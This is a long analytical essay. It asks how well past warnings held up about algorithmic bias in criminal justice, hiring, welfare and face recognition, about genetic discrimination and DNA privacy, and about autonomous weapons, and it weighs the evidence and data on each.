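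Suppose two groups have base rates of 50 and 40 per cent, close to the 51 and 39 per cent in ProPublica's data. A program flags both groups with the same predictive value and misses the same share of reoffenders in each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Rated high-risk and reoffend | 300 | 240 |
| Rated high-risk but do not reoffend | 200 | 160 |
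| Share of high-risk people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders rated low-risk | 40% | 40% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 40% | 27% |

A person who will not reoffend is much more likely to get a high-risk rating in group A than in group B. The program could raise group B's rate to 40 per cent, without changing how many reoffenders it catches, only by flagging another 80 people in that group who will not reoffend. A high-risk rating would then mean a 60 per cent chance of reoffending in group A but only 50 per cent in group B, and a judge would have reason to treat the same rating differently depending on the defendant's race.

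Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a more general version in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their three conditions were that scores are calibrated within each group, that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate. It can come close to meeting them only if one of those exceptions is close to true. The theorem does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a panel of judges.

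The theorem doesn't fully excuse COMPAS, because some imbalance was unavoidable but it could have been smaller. If COMPAS had missed 28 per cent of reoffenders in both groups, with its predictive values unchanged, the equation gives a false positive rate of 32 per cent for white defendants and a gap with Black defendants of about 13 percentage points instead of 21. The base rates are also uncertain, because they count new charges, not crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, some of the difference in base rates comes from biased records, and a score that looks calibrated may match how often people are charged rather than how often they reoffend.

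ProPublica made a mistake too. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the reporters applied a date cut-off incorrectly and kept too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent and changes the predictive values, but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica based its accusation.

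The same data also show a less well-known problem, which is that the scores overstated women's risk relative to men's. Among people rated high-risk, 47.5 per cent of women reoffended, compared with 61.2 per cent of men. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it. Ignoring sex made the scores less fair here, so hiding group membership from a program doesn't always reduce bias.

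### Compared with human decisions

None of this shows that defendants would be better off without COMPAS, because judges also make errors and leave much less evidence of them. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, point out how hard it is to establish whether a person has discriminated. A program can be run again with one detail changed to see whether the result changes. An early example is the program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used in the 1980s, which was written to imitate the admissions staff and marked down women and applicants with non-European names. It agreed with the staff at least 90 per cent of the time, so the prejudice was mostly theirs, but the program left a written record of the penalty.

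Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with people in 2018. They gave volunteers recruited online a short description of each Broward defendant, without mentioning race, and asked whether the defendant would reoffend. The volunteers' pooled answers were right 67 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for COMPAS. Like COMPAS, the volunteers wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. On this evidence COMPAS, which courts paid for, was no better or worse than untrained people.

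A simulation of bail decisions in New York was more favourable to software. Jon Kleinberg and a team of computer scientists and economists estimated in 2018 that a program could have cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42 per cent without increasing crime, while reducing racial disparities. But the simulation assumed that judges would follow the program.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson found that this led to only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. The racial gap in releases widened, largely because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges elsewhere. Alex Albright found that when the score recommended release without money bail, Kentucky judges overrode it more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.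 In both studies, even a perfectly fair score could have left Black defendants relatively worse off because of how judges used it.

The evidence on lending is also mixed. Robert Bartlett and colleagues reported in 2022 that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than white borrowers with equivalent risk. Online lenders, which rely more on algorithms, had a similar gap for conventional mortgages and a smaller one for mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

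For hiring, there is a good measure of how employers treat applicants. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies and reported in 2022 that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by about 2 percentage points. Researchers have since run similar tests on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and got results that disagree even about which groups the models favour:

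- Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested three models that match CVs to job descriptions. The models preferred white-sounding names in 85 per cent of tests, and female names in only 11 per cent.
- Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five chatbot models score about 361,000 fictitious CVs. Women got higher scores than equally qualified men, and Black men got lower ones. The researchers estimated that this would change a candidate's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.
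- David Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between a man and a woman for 70 occupations. They chose the woman 56.9 per cent of the time.
- Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) added realistic details, such as the company's name and a demand to be selective. Some models then favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points.

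The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Wilson and Caliskan used models that rank texts by similarity, whereas the others used models trained to converse, which developers try to steer away from offensive stereotypes. The prompts matter too, as Karvonen and Marks showed. All these models are now old, and an employer can't assume that a newer one has the same tilt, or that it has none. But the results count against the simple forecast that software would copy society's prejudices. A tilt towards women or minorities is still discrimination, and American law protects white men from it too.

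Leaving the final choice to a person may not help much. In another experiment, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people pick candidates with advice from a simulated AI. When the advice strongly favoured one race, participants followed it up to 90 per cent of the time.

It is not yet clear whether programs are generally worse than the people they replace. The comparisons so far tend to suggest they are not, but many are simulations or tests with invented applicants. The answer also depends on the program, the people and how they use its results.

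### How widespread is the harm?

Hiring software could do the most widespread damage, and courts have established the least about it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's AI hiring tools and was rejected every time. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that some rejections came within hours, which he takes as a sign that no person had read the application. The plaintiffs say Workday's AI learns from employers' existing workforces and so repeats their biases. Workday denies this and says its customers decide whom to reject.

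Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claim continue. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the suit together, which required meeting only a "low bar" (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In June 2026 she let the claims under California law proceed (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026), and in July she refused Workday an early appeal on the age claims (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). In September the plaintiffs asked to bring a class action over race, sex, age and disability.

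No one has proved much yet in the case against Workday. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but Workday argued in November that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. Workday also says that plaintiffs described the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If so, their rejections alone are poor evidence against the AI. These are one side's arguments, and Lin will not hear them until 9 March 2027.

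Even a small bias could harm many people. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024. If AI had scored a tenth of them and caused 1 per cent of those to be wrongly rejected, there would have been more than 356,000 unfair rejections in a single year. Those percentages are invented, but nobody outside the company has real ones. The first AI hiring case that the federal employment regulator settled involved a much cruder form of alleged discrimination. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 over software that allegedly rejected all women over 55 and all men over 60.

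Harm from face recognition is easier to see because a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family after a program matched his driving licence photo to a blurry picture of a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after such a match, most of them Black, and more cases have emerged since. In several of the cases, officers skipped basic checks such as asking for an alibi. The true number is certainly higher, because police often don't reveal that they used the software.

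*Gender Shades* is only indirect evidence about these arrests, because telling men from women is a different task from identifying a person. Better evidence comes from a 2019 test of 189 algorithms by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones, although some of the most accurate showed little difference. The companies named in *Gender Shades* had also cut their error rates sharply by the time of a re-audit in 2019.

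The Dutch childcare benefits scandal comes closest to what O'Neil feared. Between about 2005 and 2019, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay their benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, officials used a program trained on past cases to select applications to check, and it treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The country's data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was discriminatory. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

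The program was only partly to blame. It selected people for scrutiny, but officials and courts read the law so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family a whole year's benefit. Investigators had also gone after entire childminding agencies on suspicion.

Amsterdam later tried to do better with Smart Check, a program that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city left out nationality, consulted experts and tested for bias. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* reported in 2025 that the first version wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. Developers reweighted the training data, which largely fixed this. But in a live pilot in 2023, the program was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.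 The city dropped it. The episode suggests that careful design does not reliably remove bias, though the city did check for it and stopped in time.

It is still unclear whether the harm is widespread. A biased program helped decide the care of millions of American patients, and the Dutch scandal ruined families across the country, so the damage goes well beyond isolated cases. But few wrongful arrests are known, and no one has a usable count for hiring, where O'Neil's fears covered the most people. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar has argued that the harm has been milder than the research literature suggested because researchers stepped in early. He may be right, but showing that critics overstated the harm would require better measurements than anyone has published.

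### Robodebt, a disaster without machine learning

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed hundreds of thousands of people by using a simple calculation to estimate welfare debts. From 2015 the government compared the fortnightly earnings welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. Where the two differed, it spread the annual income evenly over the year and billed people for the benefits they appeared to have been overpaid.

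A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Their tax record would show A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights. On paper, they would have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight they reported earning nothing, and would owe money. The recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

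A tribunal began ruling against such debts in 2017. The department did not apply the rulings to other people, and it did not appeal them. An appeal would have put the question before a court in public. The department stopped the averaging only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. The next year the government agreed to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

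Most of the well-known warnings about algorithmic bias did not cover the kind of harm Robodebt caused. Robodebt had no training data that could be unrepresentative, and an audit by race or sex would have missed the fault, which was that it applied an invalid calculation to anyone with an uneven income.

O'Neil deserves partial credit, because she had criticized systems that harm poor people who cannot challenge the result. Danielle Citron came closer. Her 2008 article *Technological Due Process* described how programmers in Colorado had built incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, which issued hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. She proposed that agencies record how a program reached each decision and give people a real chance to contest it.

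## Did genetic data bring discrimination and the loss of privacy?

American lawmakers acted on warnings about genetic discrimination before anyone had documented much of it. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to read all of human DNA, ran from 1990 to 2003. Scientists expected it to lead to tests that would show which diseases healthy people might get, and lawyers, doctors and patients' groups worried about who else would see the results. In 1993 George Annas called DNA a coded "future diary" and argued for strict rules on the databanks that stored it.

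The warnings were that insurers would turn away or overcharge healthy people because of their genes, employers would refuse to hire them, fear of this discrimination would put people off useful tests, and people would lose control of their genetic data.

### The cases behind the warnings

The best-known early evidence came from Paul Billings, a doctor who ran a clinic for inherited diseases at a Harvard teaching hospital. He advertised in a medical journal and wrote to 1,119 genetics professionals, asking for reports of discrimination unrelated to any physical disability. *Insurers Take an Interest in Genetic Findings* (Garfinkel, 1991) reports that nearly 60 people replied and about half met his criteria. In one case, a salesman had driven for 20 years without an accident, but his car insurer cancelled his policy when it learned that he had a mild form of Charcot-Marie-Tooth disease, which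 affects the nerves and muscles. In another, a pregnant woman's fetus had tested positive for cystic fibrosis. Her health plan said it would not pay for the birth or the baby's care, and told her to have an abortion.

When Billings and colleagues published the survey in 1992, they called the people in such cases the "asymptomatic ill" and warned that a new social underclass could form. Insurers replied that the cases were probably isolated, and that nobody could check them because Billings would not identify the people involved.

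Advertising for complaints can show that discrimination exists, but not how common it is. E. Virginia Lapham and colleagues had the same problem in 1996. They approached support groups with a total of 585,000 members and got 332 volunteers, of whom 22 per cent believed that health insurers had refused them or a relative because of genetic information. People with a grievance were presumably more likely to volunteer. Many of Billings's cases also had little to do with the new science, because they were based on an existing diagnosis or a sick relative rather than a DNA test that predicted illness.

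Employers did sometimes test workers' genes. In 2001 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, sued the railway company Burlington Northern Santa Fe. The company had secretly tested the blood of workers with carpal tunnel syndrome, a wrist injury, for a rare genetic condition that might explain the injury. The company paid $2.2 million to settle.

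Congress considered its first bill on genetic discrimination in 1995 but didn't pass one until 2008. The House passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) by 414 votes to 1 and the Senate passed it unanimously, according to *Medical genetics and genomic medicine in the United States of America*. The act bars health insurers from using genetic information to decide whom to cover or what to charge, and employers from using it to decide whom to hire, fire or promote. It defines genetic information to include family medical history. It doesn't cover life, disability or long-term-care insurance.

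Supporters of the bill wanted it mainly to reassure people, so that they would take useful tests and join medical research. They didn't claim that discrimination was widespread, and the Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Discrimination*, written the month before GINA became law, notes that few cases could be documented. Employers' groups argued that existing law was enough and that a new one would invite lawsuits.

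### What the complaints show

Workers have filed few complaints under GINA. The table combines figures from the EEOC's *Bending Toward Justice* (2025) and *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021). A "charge" is a formal complaint, and one charge can allege several kinds of discrimination.

| Fiscal year | Charges with a GINA claim | All charges | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
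| 2010 | 201 | 99,922 | 0.20% |
| 2016 | 238 | 91,503 | 0.26% |
| 2017 | 206 | 84,254 | 0.24% |
| 2018 | 220 | 76,418 | 0.29% |
| 2019 | 209 | 72,675 | 0.29% |
| 2020 | 440 | 67,448 | 0.65% |
| 2023 | 361 | 81,055 | 0.45% |

In 2023 the EEOC received about 80 times as many charges of disability discrimination as charges under GINA. The jump in GINA charges in 2020 may have come from the pandemic, when some employers asked staff whether relatives had COVID-19, a question that GINA restricts. From 2016 to 2020 the EEOC closed 1,350 charges with a GINA claim. About 255 ended in a settlement or a finding that the complaint had merit, and workers received roughly $2.8 million in total from those cases.

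Even these figures overstate how often the feared harm occurred, because most of the prominent cases involved something else. The retail chain Dollar General paid $1 million in 2023 after asking 498 job applicants in Alabama about diseases in their families, but the same settlement covered applicants it had rejected for high blood pressure or poor eyesight, which is disability discrimination. The pharmacy Factor One paid $515,000 in 2024 after trying to recruit people with haemophilia in the family so that it could press them to buy their expensive medicine from it, which is nearly the opposite of what Billings feared. In the first GINA case to reach a jury, in 2015, a warehouse company had demanded cheek swabs from two workers to find out who was leaving faeces on the premises.

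Some discrimination would not show up in complaints, since rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected. Employers also still have a way to see genetic data. *The law of genetic privacy* explains that after making a conditional job offer, an American employer may require a medical examination of any scope and ask the applicant to authorise the release of medical records. Those records may contain genetic test results that the employer is not allowed to request.

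Still, hidden exclusion on a large scale seems unlikely, because the law has been enforced for more than a decade and lawyers have had an incentive to bring good cases. In 1991 Billings told Garfinkel that once a person is identified as having a genetic condition, "You are in trouble," but that overstated the risk to employment.

### Life insurance, where GINA does not apply

GINA covers employment and health insurance but not life insurance, which allows a rough comparison. If the law is what restrains companies, genetic discrimination should be more common in life insurance.

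Genetic discrimination does seem to be more common in life insurance than in employment, but this was already so before GINA passed in 2008, so the law cannot have created the difference. In *Genetic discrimination*, Wertz (2000) surveyed 1,084 geneticists and genetic counsellors, who knew of 36 individuals or families whom employers had turned away because of a genetic predisposition without symptoms, and 237 whom life insurers had. A life insurer makes one decision about each customer that may bind it for decades, so it has more reason to care about distant risks than an employer whose staff may leave in three years. To credit GINA, researchers would have to show that the difference grew after 2008, and nobody seems to have comparable figures for the later period.

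*Genetic discrimination and life insurance* (Joly, Ngueng Feze and Simard, 2013) reviewed 33 studies published between 1991 and 2012. Fourteen concluded that discrimination existed and was a concern, 16 that it existed but was rare, and three found no evidence of it. Only eight studies described any check on what participants reported, and their results were no more reassuring than the rest. Four of the eight found that discrimination was a concern, three that it was rare, and one found no evidence of it. Joly and colleagues concluded that individual cases were well documented but that the studies were too weak to show how common discrimination was. Most of the evidence also concerned a few conditions, such as Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease.

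The picture is clearer in Australia, because health insurers there must charge everyone the same for the same cover, so genes can affect the price mainly in life insurance. Sandra Taylor and colleagues reported in 2008 that 93 of 951 symptom-free clients of genetics clinics said someone had treated them badly because of their genes, most often a life insurer. The insurer PPS Mutual (2026) describes a woman with a harmful BRCA gene variant, which greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. She had preventive surgery but still faced higher premiums and a policy that excluded cancer.

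Under a self-regulated moratorium that began in 2019, Australian insurers agreed not to ask for genetic test results unless a customer wanted a large policy, such as more than A$500,000 of death cover or A$4,000 a month of income protection. Researchers at Monash University judged the moratorium inadequate in June 2023, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026). Parliament passed a ban in April 2026, and it took effect on 8 October.

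The ban stops insurers from requesting or using genetic test results when deciding whether to offer life cover or on what terms, and from asking whether a customer or a blood relative has taken a test. *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* (Cueto, 2026) reports penalties of up to A$1.65 million. Customers can volunteer a result if it does not count against them, which helps someone who did not inherit a parent's Huntington's disease. However, the Australian Parliament's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2026) exempts the name of any disease that a doctor has diagnosed in the customer or a relative. An insurer can therefore still learn that an applicant's mother had breast cancer, which GINA would not let an American health insurer use. After two months, it is too early to say how well the ban works.

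In life insurance, the warning came true for people with a few highly predictive genes, but there is no good evidence that it came true for anyone else.

### Does fear keep people from taking tests?

In a poll of 1,000 Americans cited in *What Factors Impact upon a Woman's Decision to Undertake Genetic Cancer Testing?*, nearly two-thirds said they would refuse genetic testing if employers and insurers could see the results. The question was hypothetical and worded in a way that encouraged people to say no. Better evidence comes from people who had a real choice. Robert Green and colleagues reported in 2015 that about a quarter of the patients who turned down a trial of genome sequencing gave fear of discrimination as a reason. But this evidence still relies on what people said, and some may have given that reason because it sounded more respectable than not wanting to know.

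GINA has probably calmed fewer people than its supporters hoped. *Massively Parallel Sequencing for Rare Genetic Disorders* cites early studies showing that few members of the public, and few doctors outside genetics, knew about such laws. Even a well-informed American still has reason to buy life insurance before taking a test. Fear did deter some patients from testing, as predicted, but nobody knows how many went without a test that would have helped them.

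Insurers have the opposite worry, that people who get bad genetic test results will buy more cover without disclosing the results. Economists call this adverse selection. Cathleen Zick and colleagues found some sign of it in 2005 among people who had learned whether they carried a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. About 17 per cent of those with the variant changed their long-term-care insurance within a year, compared with about 2 per cent of those without it. The sample was small, but the result suggests that banning insurers from using genetic information raises premiums for other customers.

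### Weak prediction or effective law?

There are two main explanations for why discrimination stayed rare. Most genes may predict too little to be worth using, or the law may have stopped companies from using them.

Genetic discrimination has been rare mostly because genetic information usually predicts little about a person's health. The Congressional Research Service reports that health insurers said most of it was no use for setting premiums. Many genes contribute to a common condition such as heart disease, and each usually adds only a little risk. Suppose a 40-year-old has a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying in the next year, and a common variant raises that chance by 5 per cent. On a $500,000 life insurance policy, the insurer's expected payout for the year rises from $1,000 to $1,050. Smoking can double the risk of death, so an insurer learns far more by asking whether an applicant smokes.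 Documented cases of discrimination were already scarce before GINA, which is consistent with this explanation.

But this explanation fails for the rare genes that strongly predict disease. Nearly everyone with the full Huntington's mutation will develop the disease if they live long enough, and a woman with a harmful BRCA1 variant has roughly a 70 per cent chance of breast cancer by age 80. Life insurers have used genetic test results where they could. Under their own moratorium, Australian insurers kept the right to ask for results on large policies, which suggests they found them useful.

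The law probably matters for this small group, though it is hard to say which law, at least in American health insurance. A federal act of 1996 already stopped employers' health plans from treating a genetic risk as a pre-existing condition, and many states had their own rules. Since 2014 the Affordable Care Act has banned health insurers from rejecting people or charging them more because of their health, which removed most of the reason to look at genes. The fear of mass exclusion from health insurance was therefore overstated, but Billings's cases suggest that some insurers would have excluded people with serious genetic conditions if the law had let them, so legislation may have prevented that part of the harm.

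Genetic prediction may also not stay weak. Polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants, are making some common diseases more predictable. GINA covers these scores, but *Polygenic disease risk scoring and genetic non-discrimination* points out that the act does not protect people from discrimination over an illness that a doctor has already diagnosed.

### How distant relatives reveal a person's identity

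Patients worried about insurers, but by early 2019 more than 26 million people had paid companies to read their DNA with a home ancestry test. Many used the test to find relatives, which also made it possible to identify people who had never taken one.

Relatives share stretches of DNA that they inherited from the same ancestors, and closer relatives usually share more and longer stretches. If an unknown person's DNA matches a third cousin in a database, the two probably share a pair of great-great-grandparents. A genealogist can use public records to build the cousin's family tree back to that couple, then trace the couple's other descendants to the present. The unknown person should be among them. Age, sex and place of residence rule out most candidates, and a second match from another branch of the family can rule out most of the rest.

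The method works with a small database because people have so many distant cousins. If every couple has c children who grow up and have children of their own, a person has 2c(c − 1) first cousins, 4c²(c − 1) second cousins and 8c³(c − 1) third cousins. With c = 2.5, that comes to about 8, 38 and 188, or roughly 230 in all. If a fraction f of the population is in the database, the chance that at least one of those cousins is in it is

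1 − (1 − f)²³⁰

This gives 68 per cent for a database holding one person in 200, and 99 per cent for one holding one person in 50. The calculation is too simple, because some third cousins share too little DNA to detect and whole families tend to join or stay out together.

In 2018, Yaniv Erlich and colleagues used 1.28 million DNA profiles to measure how often a search would find a person's relatives. Erlich was then chief science officer of the genealogy company MyHeritage. About 60 per cent of searches for a person of European descent found a third cousin or closer relative. The team estimated that a database covering 2 per cent of a population would provide such a match for nearly everyone in that population. People of European descent were easier to find because they had bought most of the tests.

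The team calculated that a typical match would leave about 850 candidates. Knowing where the person lived to within 100 miles would cut that to about 370, adding their age to within five years would cut it to about 33, and adding their sex would leave 16 or 17. To show that this worked in practice, the team took a woman's anonymous genome from a public research collection and identified her in about a day.

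### The Golden State Killer

Police had already used the method to identify Joseph DeAngelo, a former policeman whom they arrested in April 2018 for rapes and murders committed in California in the 1970s and 1980s. The official criminal database had not helped, because it records only a few short sections of DNA, enough to recognise a person or a close relative but not a third cousin. Investigators uploaded a fuller profile from crime-scene evidence to GEDmatch, a free website for amateur genealogists, and worked through the family trees of the people it matched. They confirmed the result with DNA from DeAngelo's car door and rubbish. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to 13 murders.

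The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that the investigators had also searched MyHeritage without the company's permission and found a closer relative there. The people whose data led to DeAngelo had mostly wanted to research their ancestors, and DeAngelo had never uploaded anything.

Few people regret this arrest, and police have since used the method to solve hundreds of other cases. The investigation of Angie Dodge's 1996 murder in Idaho shows both the danger and the benefit. In 2014 a partial match in a genealogy database led detectives to suspect Michael Usry, a filmmaker from New Orleans, until his own DNA cleared him about a month later. In 2019 a more thorough search identified the real killer and cleared Christopher Tapp, who had spent two decades in prison for the crime.

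GEDmatch changed its rules in 2019 so that police could search only the profiles of users who had agreed to it. This protects people less than it seems to, because someone who refuses still has hundreds of cousins, and police may be able to identify that person through any cousin who agrees.

### 23andMe

In 2023, hackers used passwords stolen from other websites to get into roughly 14,000 customer accounts at the ancestry company 23andMe, which had about 14 million customers. Many of the hacked customers had switched on a feature that showed them their genetic relatives, so the hackers could copy information about 6.9 million other people. It included names, birth years, ancestry and how much DNA people shared with their relatives, though not the full genetic data of everyone affected. The hackers then offered lists of customers with Jewish and Chinese ancestry for sale.

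23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and its customers' DNA data was among its most valuable assets. Attorneys general urged people to delete their data, and about 1.9 million customers asked the company to do so. More than two dozen states sued to stop a sale without each customer's consent. The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a $256 million bid. A non-profit led by Anne Wojcicki, a co-founder, then offered $305 million and completed the purchase in July. It promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. Victims of the breach had until February 2026 to claim compensation from a settlement of up to $50 million.

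The sale could have turned out worse, and no insurer or employer is known to have used the stolen data. But the main American medical privacy law generally does not apply to companies that sell tests directly to consumers, so customers had to rely largely on the company's promises and on laws that varied by state.

### What the early warnings foresaw

The general warning that people would lose control of their genetic data was right, and so was the early warning that large DNA databases would attract the police. Garfinkel's 1991 article mentions that the FBI planned to store DNA test results, and CancerNetwork's *DNA data could spawn genetic underclass says VA physician* reports concern about a Defense Department collection.

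These warnings concerned databases run by governments, hospitals and insurers, which would collect DNA from people who had little choice about it. Few people expected that customers would pay to join a private database for fun, or that a bankruptcy court would decide who got the database. The clearest missed harm is that almost anyone could be identified through a distant cousin's DNA. Annas knew that DNA reveals things about close relatives, but the concern was mostly that it might reveal their diseases.

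The oversight undermines the remedy Annas proposed. In 1995 he and two colleagues drafted a model law that would have let people control their own DNA samples and order the samples destroyed. Such a law would have helped 23andMe's customers, but it would not have protected someone whose third cousin chose to share DNA data.

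## Did autonomous weapons arrive as campaigners warned?

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action after someone switches it on. The US Defense Department adopted nearly this definition in November 2012, and most campaigners use a similar one. Whether such weapons have arrived depends heavily on what counts as selecting a target.

Taken literally, the definition covers some old weapons. A landmine explodes without anyone choosing the victim. The Phalanx, a gun that American warships have carried since 1980, can find an incoming missile by radar and shoot at it without anyone approving the shot. The Israeli Harpy, a small aircraft with a warhead, flies to an area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives into the source. If these count, campaigners were warning about weapons that had existed for decades. The British Ministry of Defence used a narrower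 definition in 2011, reserving the word "autonomous" for machines that understand a commander's intent, which no weapon of the time came close to doing.

The people who gave the warnings also disagreed about which weapons count as autonomous. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classes missile defences such as the Phalanx as merely "automatic" and the Harpy as a precursor. But it counts a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervisor has too little control to matter. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), wrote that autonomous weapons already included cruise missiles and torpedoes, though he thought these raised no new ethical questions. The fairest test is whether there is now a weapon of the kind that worried most of those giving warnings, a mobile one that searches for people or vehicles in open country and attacks those it picks out.

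### The warnings, 2007 to 2017

In August 2007 Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, wrote in the *Guardian* that the world was sleepwalking towards robots that decide whom to kill. He thought a robot arms race might start soon and be difficult to stop. The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007) reproduces the passage. The following March he told a British defence think tank that terrorists could also use such weapons. He estimated that somebody could build one for as little as £250, according to Times Higher Education's *Expert warns of robot arms race* (2008). In a newsletter article dated winter 2008, Sharkey added that the weapons would probably arrive piecemeal and with little notice.

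Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published their warning in November 2012. They cited experts who thought fully autonomous weapons could exist within 20 to 30 years, or by 2032 to 2042. They argued that such weapons could not tell civilians from fighters, that they would make it easier for leaders to go to war, and that courts would struggle to punish anyone for unlawful killings. Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty to ban the weapons before they existed. Steve Goose, who ran its arms division, expected to get one "in the near term", according to IPS's *Rights Groups Call for Ban on Futuristic Killer Robots* (2012).

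AI researchers expected autonomous weapons much sooner. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which more than 34,000 people eventually signed, said that armies could deploy them "within years, not decades". It warned that an arms race was virtually inevitable if any major power pushed ahead. It also predicted that the weapons would become as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles, and that it was only a matter of time before terrorists and warlords got them.

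In November 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a film about tiny drones that recognise faces and kill people with a small explosive charge (CHAI, *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute*, 2017). Crowder (2017), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that it was drawing hundreds of thousands of views, rare for a film about arms control.

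Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was the best-known opponent of an early ban. He argued in an IEEE Spectrum guest article, *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, that if machines could spare civilians better than soldiers do, there might be a moral duty to use them.

### Feasible sooner than Human Rights Watch thought

The 2015 letter was right that autonomous weapons would become feasible. By 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker was selling a drone that it said could recognise 64 types of military vehicle and attack them without an operator. This was nine years before the earliest date Human Rights Watch had cited for such weapons.

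Most of the robots that Sharkey and Sparrow pointed to did not arrive. Both described the US Army's Future Combat Systems, a programme supposed to produce a largely robotic force from about 2012. Sharkey put its cost at $230 billion and cited a goal set by Congress that a third of the army's ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009, and the army missed the goal by a wide margin. Autonomy came instead through small, cheap aircraft developed from toys. The signatories of the 2015 letter, who gave armed quadcopters as their example, anticipated this better than people who had relied on the Pentagon's plans.

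Some campaigners also underestimated how fast computer vision would improve. Scientific American, in an early article about Sharkey's concerns, noted that computers could not pick out a cow in a barnyard. A phone can do that now. Palmer (2009), in *Call for debate on killer robots*, reported for the BBC that Sharkey thought technology that could reliably distinguish friend from foe was at least 50 years away. That date is still far off, and recognising a tank is much easier than telling a frightened farmer from a fighter without a uniform. The second task depends on the person's intent, which an image may not show.

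### What the UN panel found in Libya

Journalists reported in 2021 that a robot might have killed people on its own for the first time. They relied on a couple of paragraphs in a long report by the UN panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya. The panel wrote that drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

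This establishes that the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes, was in Libya and that the panel believed it could attack without a live link, but not that one did. The panel identified no strike in which the drone had chosen its own target, and no victim of such a strike. Because of the "or", it is unclear which weapons did the hunting. A weapon can also have an autonomous mode that nobody switches on, and there may be no way to tell from the wreckage whether it was used. The head of STM, the Turkish manufacturer, said afterwards that the Kargu could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but nobody has published evidence that he was wrong about Libya.

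### AI guidance in Ukraine

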